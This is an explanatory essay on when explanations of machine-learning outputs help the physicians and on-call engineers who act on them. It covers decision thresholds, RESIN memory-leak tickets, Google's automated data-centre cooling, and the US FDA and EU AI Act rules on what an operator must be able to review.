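# Explanations for people who must decide on machine-learning outputs, in medicine and in production computing

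## The operator, the model's output and the cost of a mistake

A machine-learning model is a program that works out its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. Hospitals use such models to estimate what is wrong with a patient. Companies and laboratories use them to spot faults in production computing, meaning large computer systems in live use, such as cloud services, data centres and supercomputers. In both fields, the model's output often goes to a person, the operator, who decides what to do and answers for the result. Researchers have developed many methods for also giving the operator an explanation, which is information about why the model gave that output. How useful an explanation is depends first on what the operator can do and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

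### A patient with breathing failure

In acute respiratory failure, a patient can no longer breathe well enough without support. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. They can be hard to tell apart at the bedside, but doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids.

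Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2021), in *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, built a model for this situation. It takes a chest X-ray and 326 yes-or-no features derived from vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data. For each of the three conditions, it returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the condition is a cause. The scores need not add up to 1, because a patient can have pneumonia and heart failure at once. In a later experiment, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), clinicians in 13 US states saw predictions for the same three conditions. A physician who sees such scores can start one or more treatments, order another test, or wait.

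A model learns from training data, which are examples that each carry a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Here the examples came from 1,618 patients. Physicians later read each patient's whole hospital record and rated every possible cause from 1 (very likely) to 4 (unlikely). A cause counted as present if its average rating was below 2.5. Reviewers of the same patient agreed about pneumonia 78 percent of the time. The model therefore learned to predict what reviewing physicians would conclude, which could differ from what the patient had.

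Missing the cause of a patient's illness can be deadly. Ray, Birolleau and colleagues (2006), in *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly*, followed 514 patients aged 65 or over at one Paris emergency department. In the emergency room, physicians did not start 32 percent of them on a treatment that the final diagnosis called for. Of the patients who missed a treatment, 25 percent died in hospital, compared with 11 percent of the rest. The study was observational, so these patients may have been harder cases to begin with, but the link with death remained after the researchers adjusted for several signs of severity.

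Needless treatment does less harm, as far as anyone has measured. Gupta, Flanders and colleagues (2024), in *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, examined 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia at 48 Michigan hospitals and found that 12 percent did not meet the criteria for the disease. Within this group, physicians recorded harm from antibiotics in 2.1 percent of patients who took them for more than three days and in 0.4 percent of those who stopped sooner. The second figure represents a single patient, and deaths and readmissions did not differ between the two groups. The study also excluded anyone in intensive care or on a ventilator, so its patients were less ill than those in respiratory failure. A wrong diagnosis of pneumonia can also do less visible harm, because the physician may stop looking for the true illness, such as heart failure.

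### A computer that runs out of memory

The on-call engineer must respond when a live system fails or raises an alert. Suppose the alert concerns a memory leak on a compute node, one of the machines in a cluster. A program with a memory leak keeps requesting memory without releasing it, so the machine slowly runs short.

Such a warning is based on telemetry, the records that a running system keeps about itself. *AI for IT Operations (AIOps) on Cloud Platforms* (Cheng, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) divides telemetry into metrics (numbers over time, such as memory use), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and traces (the path of a single request through many services). For *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020), Ates, Aksar and colleagues trained models on metrics from a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories. For each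 45-second window on one node, a model receives 839 metrics and returns the probability that the node is healthy and the probability of each of six faults, including a memory leak.

The labels have the opposite weakness to the hospital's. Ates and colleagues ran scientific programs and injected the faults themselves, so they knew the correct label for every run. But an injected leak may not look much like one that a bad software release causes in a live service.

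*RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a live service that looks for memory leaks across millions of machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The service compares the memory use of the same program on many machines and doesn't use a classifier trained on labelled examples, but an engineer who receives one of its tickets is in much the same position as one who receives a classifier's output. If nobody acts on a real leak, the machine slows down, unrelated programs stop running, and customers' virtual machines may reboot without warning.

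Actions range from trivial to disruptive. On Azure, the median restart of a single process took 1.6 seconds. The median reboot of a whole node took about four minutes, and one in a hundred took more than 23 minutes. Before rebooting a machine in use, RESIN tries to move the customers' virtual machines elsewhere. A restart can also destroy evidence, so RESIN waits while it is still recording the contents of a suspect program's memory. Restarting does not fix the underlying fault either. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new release of a payment service that stores objects in a cache without limit. Restarting the service brings brief relief, while rolling back the release removes the root cause. The paper defines a root cause as the first link in the chain of causes, as far as engineers have traced it, where someone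 could have stepped in.

False alarms waste developers' time. Of the 291 RESIN tickets that developers explicitly resolved over 14 months, they marked only 7 as false. Another 273 tickets stayed open or unresolved, and it is unknown how many of those were false.

### When to act

Both operators face the same arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *a* the cost of acting when there is no problem, and *b* the loss from doing nothing when there is one. Both costs are in the same unit, and each counts only what the operator loses compared with the right choice. Over many similar cases, acting costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average, and holding back costs *pb*. Acting is the cheaper policy when

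*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, a missed problem is nine times as bad as needless action, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. At a probability of 0.20, the expected loss is 0.8 from acting and 1.8 from holding back, so the operator should act, even though nothing will be wrong four times out of five.

Physicians have had this rule since the 1970s. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter on probability for clinicians, puts the threshold for giving antibiotics for pneumonia caught outside hospital at possibly less than 0.10, because the treatment is safe and works well. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of mistake. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy only if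 his risk of cancer were at least 20 percent. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The probability threshold for acting on a warning depends on the action, not on the model. Suppose that restarting a process unnecessarily costs the engineer 1 unit, rebooting the node unnecessarily costs 9, and missing a leak also costs 9. The threshold is then 0.10 for the restart and 0.50 for the reboot, so a warning with a probability of 0.30 justifies restarting the process but not rebooting the node.

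All this assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches how often the problem actually occurs. Among cases with a score of 0.10, about one in ten must have the problem. It also assumes that the operator sees the score itself, and not just a yes or no that someone else produced by applying a threshold to it.

Jabbour and colleagues reported their model's accuracy at a cut-off where about half of the patients it flagged for a condition really had it. At that cut-off, the model flagged 81 percent of the patients with pneumonia and 40 percent of those without. Among 1,000 such patients, 310 of them with pneumonia (the same proportion as in the study), the model would leave 473 unflagged, and 59 of these, or about one in eight, would have pneumonia. A physician who gives antibiotics when the probability of pneumonia is above 0.10, and who has no other information,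 would therefore treat both flagged and unflagged patients. The underlying score might still change the decision, since a very low score could put a particular patient below 0.10.

### What more information can change

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* turns the same point into the rule that a test should be done only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the range of probabilities where this is possible. Below that range, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above it, even a negative result would not rule treatment out.

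An explanation, like any further information, can change a decision only if it moves the estimate across a threshold. Suppose the model gives pneumonia a score of 0.60 and the physician's threshold for giving antibiotics is 0.10. If a heat map makes the physician doubt the model and lower the estimate to 0.40, the patient still gets antibiotics. The lower estimate might still affect a different decision about the same patient, such as whether to give diuretics as well. For the engineer, the threshold that matters may be between two actions. Learning which program is leaking memory can let the engineer restart that program instead of rebooting the machine.

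In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define the value of a piece of information as how much it raises the expected result of the best possible decision. They prove that an explanation computed only from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it contains no new information.

The ideal reasoner in this proof also knows exactly how often each combination of inputs occurs with each outcome. No physician knows that about an X-ray and 326 features, and no engineer can take in 839 curves at three in the morning. An explanation can therefore help real people, but only by showing them what they would have missed. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so in practice.

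### What counts as an explanation

In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues define an explanation as the information a system provides about the cause of, and reason for, an output. They distinguish it from the interpretation, the understanding a person gains from the explanation. They also divide the operator's role between the person who handles the system and the "executor" who makes the decision. The physician and the on-call engineer do both jobs.

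People easily confuse an explanation with other information on the same screen. A confidence score of 0.85 for pneumonia is part of the output and gives no reason for it. Documentation describes the model in general, such as whose records it was trained on and how often it was right in tests, and is the same for every patient. Evidence about the case, such as a blood test result, is information about the patient that does not depend on the model.

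People most often miss the last distinction, between evidence about the problem itself and evidence about the model. When RESIN detects a possible memory leak, it attaches a report listing the places in the program's code that requested the memory. Lou and colleagues followed up 14 tickets, and in 11 of them developers used the report directly to find the fault. The report is evidence about the leaking program, whereas a heat map on an X-ray shows which regions drove the model's score. The map is easily mistaken for evidence about the patient, but the lung in a bright region may be healthy.

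Explanations come in a handful of main kinds:

- A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output; on an image it takes the form of a heat map.
- A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output.
- An example-based explanation shows earlier cases that resemble this one, with the same label or a different one.
- A rule or a surrogate model puts a short, readable approximation in place of the real model.
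- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary language, and usually comes from a large language model.

Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a method computes them after the fact for a model that nobody can read directly. The alternative is a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree.

The kind of explanation greatly affects what the operator sees. Ates and colleagues explained the same memory-leak classification in several ways. Their counterfactual explanation consisted of two metrics, both counts of memory allocations. If the curves for these metrics had been replaced with those from a healthy run, the model would have classified the node as healthy. SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method, returned 187 features with very similar weights. The node was part of an experiment, and no engineer was waiting to act on either explanation.

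### Advice and automatic action

In the examples so far, the operator could reject the model's output. The physician can see a score of 0.85 and treat for heart failure instead, and the engineer can close the ticket. Much of production computing no longer works this way. Cheng and colleagues describe a scale from fully manual operations to full automation, with systems that assist engineers and systems that engineers mainly supervise in between. Systems built on language models are still mostly at the less automated end. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, only two could change the system they monitored.

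RESIN, which has no language model in it, restarts about 1,600 processes and reboots about 4,600 nodes on its own in a typical month. Engineers limit it beforehand by listing the programs and drivers that it may safely restart, and a full reboot is the last resort. A team weighs *a* against *b* once, when it decides whether to put its program on the list, rather than each time a warning comes in.

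An explanation that comes with a model's advice arrives before the decision and can change it. When the system acts automatically, an explanation can help an engineer decide whether to take a program off the list, but it can prevent the action only if there is time to read it, and half of RESIN's process restarts take less than two seconds.

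## Why an explanation is expected when a human has the last word

People expected computer programs to give reasons for their advice long before machine learning was common. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, could display the rules behind a recommendation. Many of today's models have no such rules to display, and researchers call them black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for models too complicated for any person to follow and for models that a company keeps secret.

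For medicine, Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, put the expectation in a moderate form. If machines assist doctors and sometimes even overrule them, doctors must be able to retrace a machine's decision when they want to, though not for every output. The reasoning behind this expectation has four premises:

1. The operator answers for the outcome.
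2. An operator who answers for the outcome must be able to tell, in the case at hand, when to reject the model's output.
3. A confidence score and a figure for the model's average accuracy do not make this possible.
4. An explanation does.

The premises make an explanation sufficient, but they don't strictly imply the usual conclusion that the operator must have one. An explanation is necessary only if nothing else, such as another test or a limit on what the model may do, would serve the same purpose.

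The argument is most persuasive when the operator and the model disagree. Suppose a physician suspects heart failure and the model gives pneumonia a score of 0.85. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), drawing on the philosopher Krishnan, describes this difficulty as the reconciliation problem: a clinician who cannot follow the model's reasoning has no rational way to settle the disagreement.

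### Blame without control

People who answer for an outcome must account for it to patients, customers, an employer or a court. It seems fair to ask this only of someone who could have changed the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when automated systems fail, people are often blamed for failures they had little control over. The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

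One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open, cooling water drained away, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level. The automatic system received that measurement, while the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout.

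These operators lacked evidence about the plant, not an explanation of the automation. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is more relevant to explanations. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At a steep enough angle, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The warning was an output of the automation, and an explanation of why it had stopped might have helped the pilots. However, they had little more than four minutes between the sensors freezing and the crash, with many other alarms sounding.

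Elish's evidence is about public blame rather than legal liability, and her main cases come from outside hospitals and production computing. Her one medical case, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, is a counterexample. The machine gave six known massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the blame fell on the software and its manufacturer rather than the technicians, who could not have known about the fault. The accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry.

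Operators are held responsible for outcomes, sometimes when they shouldn't be. Adding an explanation does not fix this by itself, because an explanation gives control only to someone who also has the time and authority to act on it. An on-call engineer who has two minutes to read a list of 187 weighted features has no more control than before, though anyone who reviews the incident later may think otherwise.

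### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors use such drugs because experience and trials have shown that they work. If doctors accept a drug on this basis, they could accept a model in the same way, without needing to judge each output. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) discusses this objection, which McCoy, Brenna and colleagues raised in 2021.

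Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways that the user has to recognise and control. They also argue that a model can be both tested thoroughly and explained. Both points seem right, but neither shows that the physician must be able to judge each output.

The objection changes what the physician is responsible for. A physician who prescribes a proven drug to a suitable patient has acted properly even if the drug fails. Likewise, a physician could be responsible for using a tested model on the kind of patient it was tested on, and not for each of its mistakes. But then there is little point in giving the physician the last word, because someone who can't tell good outputs from bad ones can only make decisions worse by overruling a reliable model.

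An operator needs stronger evidence to overrule a more accurate model. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers and is right 90 percent of the time, and that wrong yeses and wrong noes are equally harmful. Before the operator learns anything about the case, the odds that the model is wrong are 1 to 9. Overruling it makes sense only if it is more likely to be wrong than right, so the operator needs a sign that is more than nine times as common when the model is wrong as when it is right. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, the sign has to be more than four times as common.

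Some signs of a bad output are strong enough to justify overriding a model, however accurate it is. A physician who notices that the X-ray belongs to another patient, for example, should ignore the score. Operators must therefore be able to spot bad outputs wherever giving them the last word is supposed to improve results. This isn't necessary where an institution has decided, on good evidence, to follow the model and take responsibility for that policy.

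### What a score and local knowledge can do

The physician in the X-ray example spotted the mix-up without an explanation, which also weakens the premise that a score and an accuracy figure are not enough. Unlike average accuracy, a confidence score varies from case to case, and if it is calibrated, the operator can combine it with facts the model did not have.

Suppose a model puts the probability of a memory leak at 0.30, and an engineer should restart the process if the probability is above 0.10. The engineer knows that a colleague has just started a job that loads a large dataset into memory. Suppose such a job is running four times as often during false alarms as during real leaks. The model's odds of a leak were 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Dividing them by four to account for the job gives about 0.11, a probability of just under 0.10. The engineer should therefore leave the process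 alone, and can decide this without any explanation of the model's output.

The calculation works only if the model's output does not already account for the job, because otherwise the engineer counts the same fact twice. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing.

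Documentation that lists the model's inputs would solve the judge's problem without explaining any particular output. The physician's problem is harder. A model that reads X-rays does not receive the crackling sounds heard through a stethoscope, but the fluid that causes them may be visible on the image. To know how much the sounds should change the score, the physician would need to know how much the fluid has already affected it.

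A calibrated score can also stop being calibrated. Rudin notes that accuracy can fall substantially when a hospital replaces its X-ray equipment, and an operator who sees a score of 0.85 could not tell from the score that it no longer means 85 percent. Operators also cannot rely on a model's uncertainty estimates to warn them. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà reported in 2020 that such estimates do not reliably identify unfamiliar cases in tabular medical data. A score combined with local knowledge can therefore be enough, as long as the operator knows what went into the score and conditions have not changed since someone checked it.

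### Can an explanation vouch for a single case?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam raised the best-known objection to the last premise in 2021. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three accept that explanations can help people examine a model's general behaviour, but argue that a user often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient and falls back on intuition. Even an accurate account of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is true. On this view, evidence that a model is safe should come from validation, which means testing it on patients for whom the correct answer is known.

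If a heat map highlights an area in which a doctor sees a kidney, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Rudin gives the example of a photograph for which the heat map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one explaining "transverse flute". Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher quoted in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, concluded after a study of such maps that they are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

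Even a somewhat informative heat map may be too weak a reason to overrule a good model. Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time, and physicians find the map odd in 30 percent of cases when the model is wrong and 10 percent when it is right. Among 1,000 patients, they would see 120 odd maps, and the model would be right in 90 of those cases. A physician who rejected the output whenever the map looked odd would lose 90 correct answers to remove 30 mistakes. The odd map is still useful, because the chance of a mistake is 25 percent when the map looks odd, compared with 10 percent overall, and that may be enough to justify a cheap further test.

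Explanations are easier to check when each input has meaning on its own. Cinà and colleagues point out that a glucose level in a health record does, unlike a single pixel. If an explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless, a physician who finds that result alarming has a specific reason to distrust the output. The argument for explanations depends on reasons like this, but they are sound only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that the model really did treat the result that way.

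Hatherley and colleagues defend even explanations that only approximate the model. They say that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. They add that in some experiments, people made better decisions when they saw explanations. Yet in an example from their paper, a manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, but really fears for their own position. Lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind. The danger is that an explanation of this kind can make an output look reasonable without showing the operator when the output would have been different.

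Validation shows only how a model performs under the conditions in which it was tested. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* notes that clinical trials often leave out the kinds of patients doctors see in practice and can quickly go out of date. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a review of research on dental X-rays and scans, adds that a model could remain accurate in a new clinic while relying on different features. Repeating the accuracy test would not reveal this, and the model might fail when conditions next change. The review recommends checking explanations as well as accuracy whenever a model moves to a new setting, though few of the studies it covered had tested their models in one.

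This reply justifies giving explanations to the people who test and monitor a model more than to the physician treating a patient. A hospital that compares hundreds of explanations from before and after it bought a new scanner may notice a shift that no single patient's explanation would reveal. A physician can report odd cases, but would still have to decide what to do for the next patient.

### Models that people can read

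Rudin accepts much of the criticism of post hoc explanations but draws a different conclusion. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the operator can't tell when. Rudin's solution is to build models that people can read, so that the explanation and the calculation are the same thing.

One of Rudin's examples is a scoring model for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. A judge answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has at least two prior arrests, and each yes adds or subtracts one point. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50.0 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent. The judge can work out the score by hand and see that it does not include the seriousness of the current crime. This removes the difficulty with COMPAS, although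 the judge must still decide how much the seriousness matters.

Simple models may be less accurate, and in medicine lower accuracy harms patients. Holzinger and colleagues assumed that the best-performing methods are often the hardest to follow. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for simplicity, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Readable results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because they let the team correct mistakes in the data. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models to fit about equally well, and that a large enough set of good models probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, though the search may fail.

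Images are harder. Rudin describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the black boxes it was derived from. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a physician looking at two matched patches of lung would see which patches it had compared, but not why it scored them as similar.

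Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would require developers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The philosopher Grote compares post hoc explanation, reliance on proven reliability and readable models in medicine, and also considers readable models the most promising. They seem the best way to meet the demand for an explanation when the physician has a table of laboratory results. The engineer whose model uses 839 metrics has less to gain from a readable model unless someone can first reduce those metrics to a few meaningful quantities.

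### How Google's cooling system lost its human vetting

In one case from production computing, engineers dropped the demand for explanations instead of meeting it. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Human operators vetted and carried out each recommendation. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a new version controlled the cooling directly.

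Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system chooses the combination that should use the least energy within safety limits, and sends it to the data centre to carry out.

The operators had prompted the change. They had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao mention no explanations of individual recommendations at either stage. Better explanations might have made the recommendations easier to vet, but the operators would still have had to carry them out.

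Several safeguards replaced the operators' judgement of each action:

- The system discards any action when it has low confidence that the action is a good one.
- It checks the remaining actions against limits that the operators have set, and a separate control system in the data centre checks them again.
- If the system violates a limit anyway, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
- Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and conventional rules then take over.

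The engineers also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline still grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. These are the developers' own figures from the system's first months, and they do not include how often a limit blocked an action or an operator switched the AI off. Data Centre Magazine (2026) called Google's use of machine learning in its data centres the most visible in the industry.

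The operators need to know which temperatures and settings are dangerous. They can work that out in advance from their knowledge of the cooling plant, without looking at the model, so they no longer need an explanation of why the model chose a setting.

### When actions can be undone

The cooling case suggests that an explanation matters less when a mistake is easy to reverse. The loss from acting needlessly is roughly the harm per minute times the minutes before someone notices, plus the loss from undoing the action. Suppose the harm is 0.1 units per minute and undoing the action adds 0.5 units. The total loss is 1 unit if someone notices after five minutes, and 288.5 units if nobody notices for two days. If failing to act on a real problem loses 9 units, the probability of a real problem needed to justify acting rises from 0.10 to 0.97. An operator can act on a weak suspicion and see what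 happens if a mistake will be noticed within minutes, but has to be almost certain beforehand if it could go unnoticed for days, which makes a good explanation much more valuable.

Being able to reverse a decision helps only if some measurement reveals the mistake before it does serious harm. A cooling setting that is too warm shows up in the temperature readings. Process restarts and node reboots, like those on Azure, are harder to undo.

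Medicine has partly reversible actions too. A physician can start antibiotics and diuretics together and stop whichever proves unnecessary. But if heart failure goes untreated overnight because the model indicated pneumonia, stopping the antibiotics in the morning does not undo the delay in treatment.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed around low-stakes decisions, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, and argues that high-stakes decisions need different treatment. If the safety limits cover everything that can go wrong, each cooling decision in a data centre is low-stakes, even when the data centre runs Google Search and Gmail and so looks like a high-stakes setting.

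The designers of Three Mile Island had planned for every risk they could think of, but someone had left a valve closed two days before the accident, and no indicator in the control room was connected to it. The operators then overrode the automatic safety system and made matters worse. The off switch in Google's data centres is safer to use because it hands control to conventional rules, not to a person who must suddenly run the plant by hand. Switching the AI off without good reason wastes some energy, so an operator can do it on a mere suspicion, without understanding the model. The operator still has to understand the cooling plant well enough to set the limits and answer for them.

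## What regulators require an operator to be able to see

The United States and the European Union both have laws on what users of medical software must be able to see. In the United States, developers can sometimes avoid regulation altogether by letting doctors review the basis of a recommendation. In the EU, regulated systems must be transparent, but this requirement does not apply to the systems discussed here until December 2027 at the earliest.

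### The American exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. Its maker must intend it:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body;
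2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines;
3. to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

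Software that fails any one of these is a device, and FDA can require the maker to get clearance or approval before selling it. Medical software therefore has to meet the fourth criterion only to qualify for an exemption, so a doctor may well use an authorised device whose reasoning nobody can review.

A commercial version of the respiratory failure model that Jabbour and colleagues built would be a device however well its maker explained it, because it analyses chest X-rays and so fails the first criterion. If the maker dropped the X-rays and kept the vital signs and laboratory results, the model could pass the first criterion, and the fourth would then matter. This would depend on how the vital signs were taken, because FDA generally counts readings from separate moments as medical information but a continuous stream as a pattern.

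### What a doctor must be able to review

FDA set out its reading of the criteria in guidance issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a consultancy's transcript of the reissued text. To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional:

- its purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for;
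- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the patient in question, including any inputs that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The first three items are documentation, and only the last changes from case to case. FDA adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps a professional, for example by showing which criteria in a treatment guideline the patient met. It expects a plain-language account of the basis for a recommendation, even when the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against information overload and wants the most useful details to come first.

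FDA's worked examples are more informative than its general recommendations. In one, a program takes the age and average daily step count of a patient with COPD and lists possible follow-ups, such as a lung function test or a scan. The program passes because it explains how it uses the two inputs, shows the patient's figures beside those of similar people, and points out problems such as days with no step count.

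Another program, which suggests follow-ups after a mammogram, fails FDA's test even though its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. Doctors cannot tell which information it takes from the record. They also lack details of the training and validation data, such as the mix of breast density and ethnicity, so they cannot judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Finally, they have no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". FDA bases its conclusion on all three gaps together, so it is unclear whether the last one alone would have been enough.

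None of these recommendations is binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something but does not require it, so developers may choose another approach. The statute still requires any approach to let the professional review the basis independently.

### Decisions too urgent to review

FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Software that searches patient records for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is also a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against an otherwise identical program that estimates longer-term risk. The cut-down respiratory model would probably be a device too, since its patients can't wait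 long for treatment.

FDA's reasoning partly concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. FDA holds that urgency makes both mistakes more likely. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this point controversial. Doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and the only support FDA cites is a paper from 2004.

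One old citation is weak support for a claim about how doctors behave today. But FDA's rule could rest on a simpler argument: people can't review the basis for a recommendation if they have no time to read it. Even that argument doesn't hold for every alarm, since a nurse might see in two seconds that a sepsis alert depends on a mistyped temperature.

In the 6 January version of the guidance, FDA had moved most of its discussion of urgency to the fourth criterion, but at least one passage still treated urgency as a reason to fail the third. National Law Review suggested that this might be an oversight, and in the January reissue FDA deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. Several of the guidance's examples still cite the third and fourth criteria together.

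### Duties to the hospital and to the doctor

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. Of the AI systems it allows on the market, those it classes as high-risk are subject to the strictest rules. These rules divide responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

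The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions covering its purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Two other items are required only "where applicable": a description of the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and information that helps the deployer interpret that output.

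Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
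- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

The item on automation bias requires only that people be made aware of the tendency. A provider could do this for doctors with a warning and a training session, without reducing how often they accept wrong advice. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which gives a regulator some grounds to ask for more.

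The deployer has its own duties under Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. A hospital could not meet the second duty by assigning oversight to whoever was on shift.

### The patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 grants a right to an explanation, which Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not, but it grants it to a person affected by a decision rather than to the operator. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

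The right is also narrow. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits it to systems listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, and excludes those listed under critical infrastructure. Most medical AI falls outside the right because it is classed as high-risk as part of a regulated product, not under Annex III. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so some patients will have the right. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides the same thing. *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives data protection law as an example.

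### Which medical systems, and from when

The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* describes two conditions that together make a medical AI system high-risk. The system must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. Annex I includes the EU's medical device rules, which generally require an outside assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The respiratory failure model would therefore almost certainly be high-risk if a company sold it in Europe.

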